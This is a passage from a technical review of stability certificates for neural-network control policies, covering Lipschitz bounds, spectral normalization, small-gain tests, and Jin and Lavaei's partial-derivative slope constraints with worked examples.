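$$|\pi(y)|\le\sigma(W_3)\,\sigma(W_2)\,\sigma(W_1)\,|y| .$$

Takase and colleagues also list the sigmoid function as suitable. Its slope is small enough, but its value at zero is 0.5, so a sigmoid network can output a nonzero action when the observation is zero, which violates the inequality.

The product of the spectral norms is often far too large, since it assumes that each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Let $W_1$ double the first of two observations and halve the second, and let $W_2$ do the reverse. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but the network $W_2\tanh(W_1y)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

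The activation functions add a second source of error. The outputs of two ReLU neurons, one receiving $y$ and the other $-y$, add up to $|y|$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each of the two weight matrices has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of their norms is 2. This product allows for both neurons responding fully at once, which never happens.

### Tighter Lipschitz bounds

A semidefinite program can remove much of this error. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. LipSDP represents each neuron by a *quadratic constraint*, a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of the neuron satisfies.

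The two-neuron network for $|y|$ shows how this works. Compare two observations that differ by $\delta$, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the resulting changes in the neurons' outputs. Because ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, $h_1$ lies between 0 and $\delta$, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and $-\delta$. Hence $h_1(\delta-h_1)\ge0$ and $h_2(-\delta-h_2)\ge0$. Expanding the right-hand side confirms that

$$\delta^2-(h_1+h_2)^2=(\delta-h_1+h_2)^2+2h_1(\delta-h_1)+2h_2(-\delta-h_2).$$

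All three terms on the right are nonnegative, so the output never changes by more than the observation does, and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The factors of 2 in front of the constraints are *multipliers*. In a larger network, LipSDP searches for nonnegative multipliers, one per neuron, that give the smallest provable Lipschitz bound.

The original version also allowed multipliers that couple different neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that later work found counterexamples to that version, and uses one multiplier per neuron to avoid them.

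Any valid set of multipliers gives a valid bound, though not necessarily the tightest, so *ECLipsE* (2024) chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, solving a small SDP for each. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each SDP with a formula. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) develops tighter formulas of the same kind.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compared these methods on random ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs. They drew each layer's spectral norm at random between 0.8 and 2.5.

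| Method | Bound, 5 layers of 40 neurons | Bound, 25 layers of 60 neurons | Time for the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 24.3 | 106,596 | negligible |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.7 | 270 | 0.05 s |
| ECLipsE | 4.9 | 34 | 44 s |
| LipSDP | 3.8 | 7.9 | 417 s |

The product is about 6 times the LipSDP bound for the smaller network and about 13,000 times for the larger one, because the excess compounds with every layer. Policies for physical control often have only two or three hidden layers, so the smaller network is more representative. The excess also depends on the weights. In the random networks of *ECLipsE*, the product was only 19 percent above that method's bound at two layers and about twice the bound at 100 layers. None of these networks was a trained policy.

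Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), exact algorithms take exponential time in general. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes the constant exactly for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. Such a network divides the observation space into polyhedra and is affine on each. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the matrices in these affine maps. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on this constant and repeatedly splits the region with the largest upper bound.

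Sampling the network's slope at many observations is much easier, but Xu and Sivaranjani point out that it gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

They also compute bounds that hold only within a given distance of a chosen observation. For a network with five layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was 67. Their most accurate method gave 12.2 within a distance of 5 and 0.95 within 0.04. Within 0.0016 it gave 0.235, which matches the slope at the center to three digits.

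A local bound can support a small-gain proof if the observations stay where the bound holds. Suppose time is discrete, the policy's bound holds for observations of size up to $r$, the loop starts at rest, and the plant responds to an action no earlier than the next step. If the closed-loop bound is $\gamma$, then a disturbance with L2 norm at most $r/\gamma$ keeps the L2 norm of the observations within $r$, so no single observation exceeds $r$ in size. The certificate then covers only small disturbances, but it allows the policy to respond more strongly near equilibrium.

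### Policies with a built-in limit

Instead of measuring the Lipschitz constant after training, one can fix a limit beforehand. Takase and colleagues adapt *spectral normalization*, a technique that researchers first used to steady the training of image generators. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\hat W=\frac{\delta}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

which has spectral norm exactly $\delta$. A network with three such matrices then has a gain of at most $\delta^3$, whatever the training algorithm does. The algorithm itself needs no other change.

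The limit is as loose as the product it comes from. A network whose layers stretch different directions may have a true gain far below $\delta^3$, but normalization still restricts each layer, so the network cannot use the difference. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) measured the effect on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and playing Pong. Policies with smaller Lipschitz bounds withstood noise and deliberate attacks better than unconstrained ones, but spectral normalization severely reduced performance without disturbances. A newer design, the Sandwich layer, improved robustness without that loss. Its formula satisfies the LipSDP inequality for every choice of parameters, so a single weight matrix can have a large norm if its neighbors compensate.

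The choice of layer sometimes matters less. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares layer types in networks that represent a stability certificate instead of a policy. For a pendulum, the certified region, which the state provably never leaves, covered 60 percent of the state space with spectral normalization and 74 percent with Sandwich layers. For a cart balancing a pole, the figures were 5.3 and 5.4 percent.

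### The plant's gain from a model

For a linear plant $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$ with $y_k=Cx_k$, the L2 gain is the *H-infinity norm*. With one input and one output, as in the generator example, it is the height of the tallest peak in the frequency response. With several, the response at frequency $\omega$ is a matrix, and the norm is

$$g_G=\max_\omega\ \sigma\big(C(e^{j\omega}I-A)^{-1}B\big).$$

Evaluating this expression on a grid of frequencies can miss a narrow peak. An LMI avoids the problem. If some positive definite $P$ satisfies

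$$\begin{bmatrix}A^\top PA-P+C^\top C & A^\top PB\\ B^\top PA & B^\top PB-\gamma^2I\end{bmatrix}\prec0,$$

then multiplying by the vector $(x_k,u_k)$ on both sides shows that $V(x)=x^\top Px$ is a storage function, so $\gamma$ is an L2 bound. For a stable linear plant this test has no conservatism, since a solution exists for every $\gamma$ above the true gain. The small-gain condition of Wang, Seiler and colleagues reduces to this LMI when the plant is linear, the policy observes the whole state and no other uncertainty is present. They set $\gamma$ to $1/\ell$, so a solution exists exactly when the plant's gain times $\ell$ is below 1.

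A nonlinear plant has no frequency response of this kind, but the storage inequality still applies. If the plant is linear apart from a remainder with limited slope, one can treat the remainder in the same way as a neuron. Take $\dot x=-x+v+u$ with $y=x$, where $v$ is an unknown function of $x$ that lies between 0 and $0.5x$. It satisfies $v(0.5x-v)\ge0$. With $V=2x^2$,

$$\dot V+y^2-4u^2=-(x-2u)^2-2(x-2v)^2-8v(0.5x-v)\le0,$$

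so the gain is at most 2 for every such remainder. No smaller number works for all of them, because with $v=0.5x$ the gain is exactly 2. For larger plants, an SDP finds the function $V$ and the multiplier, here 8.

If the equations are polynomials, $V$ can be a polynomial too. We then require $\gamma^2u^2-y^2-\dot V$ to be a sum of squares of polynomials, and finding such a $V$ is again an SDP. For $\dot x=-x-x^3+u$ and $y=x$, with $V=x^2$ and $\gamma=1$, the expression equals $(x-u)^2+2x^4$, so the gain is at most 1. The SDPs grow quickly with the number of states and the polynomial degree.

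Some nonlinear plants have no global bound. Reversing the sign of the cubic term, for example, gives $\dot x=-x+x^3+u$, and without control the state diverges whenever $|x(0)|>1$. A bound for such a plant can hold only within a region, and the proof must also show that the closed-loop state stays in that region.

### Why measurements give only a lower bound

Engineers often have no reliable model of the plant, only recordings of its inputs and outputs. Zakwan and colleagues write that the small-gain theorem applies to a plant with a "known (or estimated)" gain, and they set the controller's gain just below the reciprocal of that value. The guarantee depends on the value being an upper bound on the plant's true L2 gain, which is the largest ratio of output norm to input norm over all possible inputs. An experiment tries only some of those inputs. Even with perfect sensors and a plant that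 starts at rest, the largest observed ratio can be lower than the true gain but never higher.

An underestimated gain can lead the small-gain test to accept an unstable loop. Suppose an engineer excites the single generator from the previous section, whose L2 gain is 5.03, with sinusoids at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 rad/s. The largest measured amplification is only 2.54, at 0.8 rad/s, because the test frequencies straddle the resonance. With this estimate, the small-gain test accepts any policy with a gain up to 0.39.

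Now suppose the policy multiplies the rotor angle by 0.38 for 1.85 seconds, then by −0.38 for 1.41 seconds, and repeats. The estimated loop product is about 0.96, so the policy passes the test. But the policy can weaken the restoring force on each outward swing and strengthen it on the way back. The swings then grow by about 8 percent every half cycle, without limit. The true loop product is 1.91, so the test would have rejected the policy if it had used the correct gain.

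More data brings the estimate closer to the plant's true gain, but doesn't make it an upper bound without further assumptions, because the plant could respond more strongly to an untested input. For example, it is enough to assume that the plant is linear with a known number of states and that the measurement noise has a known limit. One can then compute an upper bound on the gain of every such plant consistent with the recordings, though this bound is guaranteed only if the assumptions hold.

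### The aircraft experiment

Takase and colleagues tried the small-gain method on NASA's generic transport model of a 5.5-percent-scale, twin-engine airliner. They used a linear model of the airliner's motion at one flight condition, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. The policy had two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. Its inputs were the deviations in forward speed, vertical speed, pitch rate and pitch angle, and its output moved the elevator, a control surface on the tail. They trained the policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

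The plant's L2 gain is 30.8, so the policy's gain has to stay below $1/30.8\approx0.0325$. For three weight matrices with equal norms, this means norms below 0.319, and Takase and colleagues chose 0.31. The loop product is then

$$30.8\times0.31^3\approx0.918,$$

and the closed-loop bound is $30.8/(1-0.918)\approx374$. Takase and colleagues describe their condition as keeping the gain of the feedback system below 1, but the quantity below 1 is the loop product. The bound of 374 is twelve times the gain of the aircraft without any policy. It proves that the loop is stable and says little about how well it rejects disturbances. Norms of 0.2 would lower the bound to 41, but only by making the policy's response weaker still.

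PPO without normalization produced matrices with norms of 9.598, 9.360 and 2.411. Their product is about 217, which gives a loop product of roughly 6,700. This figure is not evidence of instability. Takase and colleagues found a region of attraction for the same unconstrained policy using a second method, which analyzes the trained weights directly.

The normalized policy's learning curve stayed below that of unconstrained PPO, and Takase and colleagues call its performance insufficient. They plot the difference without giving a number for it, and attribute it to the strict limit on the policy's gain.

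The strict limit seems to come from the aircraft model's *phugoid*, a slow exchange of speed and height with a period of about 28 seconds. The model's response peaks at the phugoid's frequency, while its gain for a constant elevator deflection is only about 8. Training episodes lasted at most 10 seconds, so the phugoid barely had time to develop.

The choice of units adds to the problem. The test combines speeds in meters per second and angles in radians into a single length, and forward speed accounts for nearly all of the plant's gain of 30.8. The policy has one gain limit for all observations, so a pitch error of 0.1 radians (almost 6 degrees) has the same maximum effect on the elevator as a speed error of 0.1 m/s. Measuring forward speed in tens of meters per second would cut the plant's gain to about 3.3. The policy could then respond more than nine times as strongly to the other three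 observations with the same loop product. This rescaling is legitimate because it changes how the signals are described without changing the loop.

Takase and colleagues could not use the method on their other task, an inverted pendulum. They linearized the pendulum around its upright position, where it is unstable. With their parameters, a small uncorrected deviation grows by about 38 percent every 0.1-second step. A brief push therefore produces an output with infinite energy, so the plant lacks the finite L2 gain that the test requires.

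The same obstacle arises for every unstable plant. A policy that always outputs zero has zero gain and would pass the test with any finite plant gain, so the plant has to be stable without the policy. Jin and Lavaei meet this requirement with a built-in stabilizing controller, and the docking spacecraft, which would otherwise drift, meets it with a linear controller. The small-gain test then limits how large the network's corrections to that controller can be.

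### Later uses of Lipschitz limits

Other certificates have since adopted Lipschitz limits on policies. *ContractionPPO* (2026) constrains the Lipschitz constants of a PPO policy and of a second network that measures the distance between trajectories, and uses them to derive an explicit bound on how fast nearby trajectories converge. *Neural-ESO* (2026) combines a network with an observer, an algorithm that estimates what the sensors do not measure directly. Its small-gain conditions include the network's Lipschitz constant, which can be tuned to trade flexibility for robustness. These conditions guarantee that the errors eventually stay within a fixed distance of zero, which is weaker than convergence to zero. The approach also extends to policies with memory, such as the recurrent controllers of Zakwan and colleagues, which have a prescribed L2 bound.

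Wang, Seiler and colleagues address the main weakness of the test, which is that a single number describes the whole network. When the policy observes the full state, the Lipschitz bound amounts to the inequality $|\delta u|^2\le\ell^2|\delta y|^2$ between changes in action and observation. They replace it with a general quadratic inequality,

$$\delta y^\top Y_1\,\delta y+2\,\delta y^\top Y_3\,\delta u+\delta u^\top Y_2\,\delta u\le0,$$

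and let an algorithm adjust the three matrices to suit the plant. Setting $Y_1=-I$, $Y_2=I/\ell^2$ and $Y_3=0$ recovers the small-gain test. A general $Y_1$ can weight the observations differently, which includes changes of units like the one for the aircraft. The cross term $Y_3$ carries information about direction. For example, the policy $u=-5y$ satisfies $u(u+5y)\le0$, so $uy$ is never positive. That is enough to prove that its loop with $\dot x=-x+u$ is stable, although the small-gain test rejects it.

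In the docking example, this extra information reduced the bound on the incremental gain more than a tighter Lipschitz estimate did. With the small-gain test, the bound ranged from 2.10 with the loosest of six estimators to 1.79 with the tightest. With the adjustable matrices, it ranged from 1.48 to 1.23, so even the loosest estimator gave a smaller bound than the small-gain test did with the tightest.

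The new method also keeps the small-gain test's main advantage, which is that the size of its plant LMIs does not depend on the network's depth. Wang, Seiler and colleagues tested both methods on artificial plants with networks of 50 neurons per layer. The full SDP, which includes every layer, ran out of memory on a laptop at 80 layers. With 5,000 layers and a five-state plant, the small-gain test still gave a bound of 10.29, and the new method gave 7.72.

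## Certifying all policies whose partial derivatives stay within bounds

The small-gain test rejects the policy $u=-5y$ because it uses only the size of the policy's response. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Smoothness for Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, instead set a lower and an upper limit on how strongly each action responds to each observation, and their test certifies every policy that stays within these limits. The limits can express that a policy always acts against a deviation, or that one generator's controller does not respond to another generator's frequency. The test does not need the exact weights, as they point out, so one certificate can cover a network whose weights are still changing, provided that the limits hold throughout.

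### A range for every slope

Let $\pi_i$ be the $i$th action and $y_j$ the $j$th observation. The partial derivative $\partial\pi_i/\partial y_j$ is the slope of that action when only that observation changes. Jin and Lavaei assume that

$$\underline\xi_{ij}\le\frac{\partial\pi_i}{\partial y_j}(y)\le\overline\xi_{ij}$$

for all observations $y$. A policy with two actions and three observations has six slopes, each with its own range. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but the argument still works if the ranges include the slopes on both sides of each kink.

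A storage-function proof needs inequalities between signals, so the next step is to turn the ranges into such inequalities. Suppose $\pi(0)=0$, and take a policy with one action and two observations. Setting the observations to zero one at a time splits the action into two terms:

$$\pi(y_1,y_2)=\underbrace{\pi(y_1,y_2)-\pi(0,y_2)}_{q_1}+\underbrace{\pi(0,y_2)-\pi(0,0)}_{q_2}.$$

Only $y_1$ changes in the term $q_1$. By the mean value theorem, $q_1$ equals $y_1$ times some slope within the range for $y_1$. The same holds for $q_2$ and $y_2$. In general, action $i$ splits into terms $q_{ij}$, one per observation, and each $q_{ij}$ lies between $\underline\xi_{ij}y_j$ and $\overline\xi_{ij}y_j$. Hence

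$$\varphi_{ij}=(q_{ij}-\underline\xi_{ij}y_j)(\overline\xi_{ij}y_j-q_{ij})\ge0 .$$

This is a quadratic constraint like the ones that LipSDP uses for single neurons, but here it describes one part of the whole network's response. Expanding it gives

$$\varphi_{ij}=-\underline\xi_{ij}\overline\xi_{ij}\,y_j^2+(\underline\xi_{ij}+\overline\xi_{ij})\,y_jq_{ij}-q_{ij}^2 .$$

It is safer to implement the method from this expression than from the block matrix in which Jin and Lavaei collect the constraints, because the printed matrix has the wrong sign on its middle term. The inequality in their proof has the correct sign. The error has no effect for symmetric ranges, where the term vanishes, but for a one-sided range it amounts to certifying $-\pi$ instead of $\pi$.

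### A policy that the small-gain test rejects

For the one-state plant $\dot x=-x+u$ with $y=x$ and any policy with $\pi(0)=0$ and slope between $-5$ and $0.5$, the closed loop is $\dot x=-x+\pi(x)+w$, where $w$ is the outside input. The plant's gain is 1 and the policy's gain can reach 5, so the small-gain test fails.

Now try the storage function $V=x^2$, and write $q$ for $\pi(x)$:

$$\dot V=-2x^2+2xq+2xw .$$

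Because the slope never exceeds 0.5, $xq\le0.5x^2$, and therefore $\dot V\le-x^2+2xw$. The last term satisfies $2xw\le\tfrac12x^2+2w^2$, since the difference between the two sides is $2(w-\tfrac12x)^2$. So

$$\dot V\le2w^2-\tfrac12x^2 ,$$

and integrating over time gives

$$\|x\|_2^2\le4\,\|w\|_2^2+2\,x(0)^2 .$$

The loop's L2 gain is at most 2 for every policy in the set. This bound can't be lowered, because the set includes $\pi(x)=0.5x$, which gives a gain of exactly 2. The certificate also covers $-5x$, $-5\tanh x$ and a network that switches between them at any time.

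This argument did not use the lower limit of $-5$, so $-500$ would give the same bound. With a single state, a stronger push toward zero only brings the state back faster. Both limits matter when a plant with more states responds late, because a strong correction then arrives after the state has started to return and pushes it too far.

A solver has to find such an argument without being told which inequality to use. It treats $q$ as a free variable and searches for numbers $p\ge0$, $\lambda\ge0$ and $\gamma$ such that $V=px^2$ satisfies

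$$\dot V+\lambda\varphi\le\gamma w^2-\tfrac1\gamma x^2$$

for all $x$, $q$ and $w$. In this example $\varphi=2.5x^2-4.5xq-q^2$. The smallest possible $\gamma$ is 2, with $p=1$ and $\lambda=4/11$, and expanding both sides confirms the solution:

$$\dot V+\tfrac4{11}\varphi=2w^2-\tfrac12x^2-2\big(w-\tfrac12x\big)^2-\tfrac1{11}(x-2q)^2 .$$

Since $\varphi$ is nonnegative for every policy in the set, dropping it and the two squares leaves the inequality found by hand.

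### The general program

For a linear plant $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ whose policy observes the state, stack all the terms $q_{ij}$ into one vector $q$. A matrix $W$ of zeros and ones adds them up again, so that $\pi(x)=Wq$. With $V(x)=x^\top Px$, the requirement becomes

$$\dot V+\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\varphi_{ij}<\gamma|w|^2-\tfrac1\gamma|x|^2$$

whenever $x$, $q$ and $w$ are not all zero. Both sides are quadratic in these variables, so the requirement is the matrix inequality

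$$\begin{bmatrix}A^\top P+PA+\tfrac1\gamma I & PBW & PB\\ W^\top B^\top P & 0 & 0\\ B^\top P & 0 & -\gamma I\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}M(\lambda,\xi) & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix}\prec0 ,$$

where $M(\lambda,\xi)$ is the matrix of the sum $\sum\lambda_{ij}\varphi_{ij}$ in the variables $x$ and $q$. The unknowns are a positive semidefinite $P$ and the nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_{ij}$.

Suppose the solver finds a solution. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the vector $(x,q,w)$ recovers the scalar inequality. Along any real trajectory of the loop, every $\varphi_{ij}$ is nonnegative, so one can drop the sum and obtain the *dissipation inequality*

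$$\dot V\le\gamma|w|^2-\tfrac1\gamma|x|^2 .$$

Integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

$$V(x(T))+\frac1\gamma\int_0^T|x|^2dt\le V(x(0))+\gamma\int_0^T|w|^2dt .$$

The first term is nonnegative. Dropping it and multiplying by $\gamma$ shows that the state's energy is at most $\gamma^2$ times the energy of $w$, plus $\gamma V(x(0))$. Control theorists call this use of nonnegative multipliers the *S-procedure*.

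Jin and Lavaei raise $\gamma$ step by step, but a single SDP can minimize it instead. If we multiply the whole inequality by $\gamma$ and take $\gamma P$ and $\gamma\lambda_{ij}$ as the unknowns, only $\gamma^2$ remains, and it appears linearly. The slope limits can't be made unknowns in the same way, because they multiply the $\lambda_{ij}$. Finding the largest slopes that the test can certify therefore requires solving the program repeatedly with different limits.

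The size of the SDP depends on the plant, and the number of weights in the network does not affect the SDP. For ten generators with twenty states and ten actions in total, there are 200 terms $q_{ij}$, and the matrix has 230 rows. If each controller observes only its own rotor's angle and speed, 20 terms remain and the matrix has 50 rows.

Jin and Lavaei define the L2 gain as the largest ratio of $\|y\|_2$ to $\|u\|_2$, where $u=\pi(y)+w$ is the total control signal. Their theorem instead bounds the ratio of $\|y\|_2$ to the norm of the exploration noise, which is $w$ here, and this bound certifies the loop. The ratio to $u$ cannot certify the loop because it is the gain of the plant alone, which no policy can change. For the one-state plant it equals 1, even under the policy $2y$, whose loop $\dot x=x+w$ is unstable.

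The dissipation argument never uses the theorem's requirement that $A$ be stable. For example, for the unstable plant $\dot x=x+u$ and a policy with slope between $-5$ and $-2$, choosing $V=x^2$ gives $\dot V\le-2x^2+2xw\le w^2-x^2$, so the loop has an L2 bound of 1. $A$ must be stable only when every range contains zero, because the certified set then includes the zero policy. In practice the ranges usually do contain zero, since a policy that ends in a tanh layer has slopes close to zero for large observations and can meet a limit like $-2$ only near equilibrium.

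The splitting argument also applies to the difference between the policy's responses to two observations. For a linear plant, the same $P$ and $\lambda_{ij}$ therefore prove an incremental L2 bound of $\gamma$, provided both runs use the same weights at the same times. The condition $\pi(0)=0$ is then unnecessary, so the policy can have biases.

### How sparsity and one-sided slopes enlarge the certified set

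To illustrate the advantage of separate ranges, Jin and Lavaei use a function with outputs $\tanh(0.5x_1)-ax_1$ and $\sin x_2$, where $a$ is an unknown number between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but one cannot tell from this constant that each output depends on only one input, or that the slope of the $x_1$ output always lies between $-0.1$ and $0.6$.

The effect on a certificate can be large. Consider two coupled subsystems, in which $x_2$ drives $x_1$ strongly but $x_1$ has no effect on $x_2$:

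$$\dot x_1=-x_1+4x_2+u_1,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2+u_2 .$$

The plant's L2 gain is 4.24, so the small-gain test accepts Lipschitz constants up to 0.236. A policy can destabilize the system if $u_2$ responds to $x_1$, because this closes a loop through the strong coupling. That loop cannot exist if each action depends only on its own subsystem's state. Setting the upper and lower bounds on $\partial u_1/\partial x_2$ and $\partial u_2/\partial x_1$ to zero imposes this restriction. The SDP then certifies all policies whose remaining partial derivatives lie between $-\ell$ and $\ell$, for any $\ell$ below 1. With one-sided ranges, it certifies partial derivatives from any negative number up to just below 1.

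| What the test knows about the policy | Certified limit |
|---|---|
| All four slopes within $\pm\ell$ | $\ell$ at most 0.167 |
| Lipschitz constant at most $\ell$ | $\ell$ below 0.236 |
| Cross slopes zero, own slopes within $\pm\ell$ | $\ell$ below 1 |
| Cross slopes zero, own slopes between $-L$ and $\ell$ | $\ell$ below 1, any $L$ |

The top row shows that bounding each partial derivative separately can also give worse results than bounding the Lipschitz constant. If all four partial derivatives can independently reach $\ell$, the policy's Lipschitz constant can be as large as $2\ell$. At $\ell=1/6$, one such policy already makes the loop accumulate disturbances like an integrator. Jin and Lavaei write that their constraint reduces to the Lipschitz constraint for a suitable choice of multipliers, but this is not always true when an action depends on several observations. If a Lipschitz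 bound $\ell$ is also known, one can add the constraint $\ell^2|x|^2-|Wq|^2\ge0$ to the program with its own multiplier.

In the aircraft-formation and power-grid experiments, sparsity and one-sided ranges together roughly tripled the limit that the Lipschitz constraint alone could certify. The one-sided ranges came from noting which slopes kept the same sign during training, up to a small margin. This suggests a range but does not prove it, because a slope may differ at inputs that did not occur in training. The certificate holds only if training enforces the range or a calculation from the weights confirms it.

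### Nonlinear plants and integral quadratic constraints

Real plants also have the remainder $g_t(x)$, such as the grid's sine terms. Jin and Lavaei treat it as a second uncertain component next to the policy, with output $v=g_t(x)$, and describe it by an *integral quadratic constraint* (IQC). An IQC is a quadratic inequality that a component's input and output satisfy after integration over time, though it may fail at individual moments. To state one, pass $x$ and $v$ through a chosen stable linear filter $\Psi$ and call the result $z$. The component satisfies the IQC if

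$$\int_0^Tz^\top M_g\,z\,dt\ge0\qquad\text{for every }T\ge0 .$$

A component that satisfies this for every $T$ meets a *hard* IQC. A *soft* IQC requires it only in the limit of infinite $T$, which is not enough for the proof below.

The constraint $v(0.5s-v)\ge0$ from the previous section, where $s$ is now an angle difference, holds at every moment and needs no filter. A filter adds memory, which makes it possible to use the fact that the remainder is an increasing function. Let $v=f(s)$ with $f$ increasing and $f(0)=0$, and let $F$ be the integral of $f$ from zero. $F$ is convex and nonnegative, so for any delay $\tau$

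$$F(s(t-\tau))\ge F(s(t))+v(t)\,\big(s(t-\tau)-s(t)\big).$$

If $s$ is zero before time 0, rearranging and integrating gives

$$\int_0^Tv(t)\,\big(s(t)-s(t-\tau)\big)\,dt\ge0 .$$

The output of an increasing function correlates at least as strongly with its present input as with any earlier input. Averaging this inequality over many delays with decaying weights gives the *Zames–Falb* constraints, which a filter with a few states can represent. Replacing $s$ with $s-2v$ also accounts for the slope limit of 0.5. Jin and Lavaei use these constraints for the sine terms in both their experiments.

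The derivation uses the same function $F$ at two different times, so it fails if the remainder changes with time or the policy is still being trained. It also requires $F$ to be increasing and, with several outputs, to be the gradient of a convex function. Few policies meet these conditions, so Jin and Lavaei developed the slope constraint, which only has to hold at each instant.

The extended program uses a storage function of both the plant's state and the filter's state. Its solution satisfies

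$$\dot V+z^\top M_g\,z+\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}\varphi_{ij}\le\gamma|w|^2-\tfrac1\gamma|x|^2 .$$

The term $z^\top M_gz$ may be negative at some moments, so it cannot be dropped as the $\varphi_{ij}$ were. But its integral up to any time $T$ is nonnegative, so integrating the inequality gives the same L2 bound as before.

In the one-state example, add a remainder $v$ between 0 and $0.3x$, so the loop becomes $\dot x=-x+v+\pi(x)+w$. With $V=x^2$, $\dot V\le-0.4x^2+2xw$, and the L2 gain bound rises from 2 to 5. If the remainder could reach $0.5x$, no certificate would exist, because the remainder and a policy with slope 0.5 would together cancel the plant's $-x$ term and leave $\dot x=w$.

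Slope limits often hold only in part of the state space, such as where angle differences are below 60 degrees. Jin and Lavaei allow for this in their theorems, but they do not prove that the state stays there. The integrated inequality can be used to prove it. For a loop that starts at rest, the inequality gives $V\le\gamma\|w\|_2^2$ at all times, so the state stays in the region if every state that satisfies this bound lies inside it. In the one-state loop without a remainder, $|x|\le\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2$. If the slope limits hold only for $|x|\le1$, the certificate holds for disturbances with an L2 norm up to 0.707.

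### What a failed search proves

When the SDP has no solution, either some policy within the limits destabilizes the plant or the test is too conservative to certify a safe set. For linear plants, Jin and Lavaei narrow this down with a necessity theorem about a *surrogate set*, which contains every collection of terms $q_{ij}$ that respects the slope limits, whether or not a single network could produce it. They prove that if the plant is stable in a loop with every member of this set, the SDP has a solution. Together with the dissipation argument, this makes the SDP an exact test for the surrogate set.

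The proof is geometric. For every signal $q$ with unit energy, let the plant respond with $x$, and record the energy versions of all the $\varphi_{ij}$ as the coordinates of one point. If some point had only nonnegative coordinates, a member of the surrogate set could produce that $q$ from that $x$, and the loop would sustain a signal without any input. Robust stability rules this out, and Jin and Lavaei show that it keeps the points at least a fixed distance from the region of nonnegative coordinates. The set of points also has a convex closure, because two signals can be mixed by adding a scaled copy of one to a scaled and long-delayed copy of the other, so that their energies add. A plane therefore separates the points from the nonnegative region, and its coefficients are the multipliers $\lambda_{ij}$. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma then supplies the matrix $P$. The mixing step needs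 a linear plant that does not change with time, so the theorem does not extend to plants with a remainder $g_t$.

The surrogate set is larger than the set of real policies for two reasons. First, its terms can vary independently. For the policy $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$, the slopes in $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal at every observation, but a member of the surrogate set can combine the largest slope for $y_1$ with the smallest for $y_2$. Second, its terms can have memory, because the proof limits their energy over time, not their values at each moment.

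The generator from the earlier sections, $\ddot y+0.2\,\dot y+y=u$, shows how much the memory matters. Suppose the policy observes only the angle $y$ and has slopes within $\pm\ell$. The SDP has a solution only for $\ell$ below 0.199, the reciprocal of the plant's gain of 5.03. A response with memory explains why. If $u(t)=-0.2\,y(t-\pi/2)$, then $y=\sin t$ solves the equation exactly, because the delayed response cancels the damping and the generator swings forever. An ordinary feedforward network cannot respond in this way. If its weights are fixed, $\pi(0)=0$ and its slopes stay within $\pm0.9$, the generator always returns to rest without a disturbance. The quantity

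$$\tfrac12\dot y^2+\tfrac12y^2-\int_0^y\pi(s)\,ds$$

is positive away from equilibrium and falls at the rate $0.2\,\dot y^2$. So for fixed networks the certified limit is less than a quarter of what is safe. Part of this margin is useful if the weights can change, since switching slopes at the right moments can make the swings grow, as in the previous section's example.

The printed theorem refers only to the stability of "the feedback interconnection" with a controller from the surrogate set, but the proof assumes stability for every controller in that set. The theorem would be false as a claim about a single controller. For $\dot x=-x+u$ and slopes between $-2$ and 2, the policy that always outputs zero gives a stable loop, but the SDP has no solution because a slope of 2 makes the loop unstable.

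### What later methods kept and what they replaced

The most influential change was to describe the network's individual neurons instead of its overall slopes. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, cite the partial-derivative approach and replace it with a quadratic constraint on each activation function. They keep the quadratic storage function, the SDP and the IQCs for uncertain plants. Their test needs the trained weights and certifies one network at a time, not a whole set of policies, but it retains the relations between slopes that splitting into terms $q_{ij}$ discards. Certificates from 2026 still use this approach, including those in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) and *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for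 Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026). However, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses ordinary quadratic constraints and leaves the extension to IQCs for future work.

*Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (2021), by other authors, also certifies a class of policies. It describes the policies only by a Lipschitz bound but describes the plant in more detail, with separate limits for each component of the plant's nonlinear part.

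*Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity* (Montazeri Hedesh and Siami, 2024) keeps a separate limit for each pair of action and observation. For a network with tanh or ReLU neurons and no biases, it takes the absolute value of every weight and multiplies the resulting matrices. Each entry of the product limits how strongly one action can respond to one observation. The entries also bound the partial derivatives, because activation slopes between 0 and 1 cannot increase the contribution of any path through the network. They can therefore serve as ranges in Jin and Lavaei's SDP.

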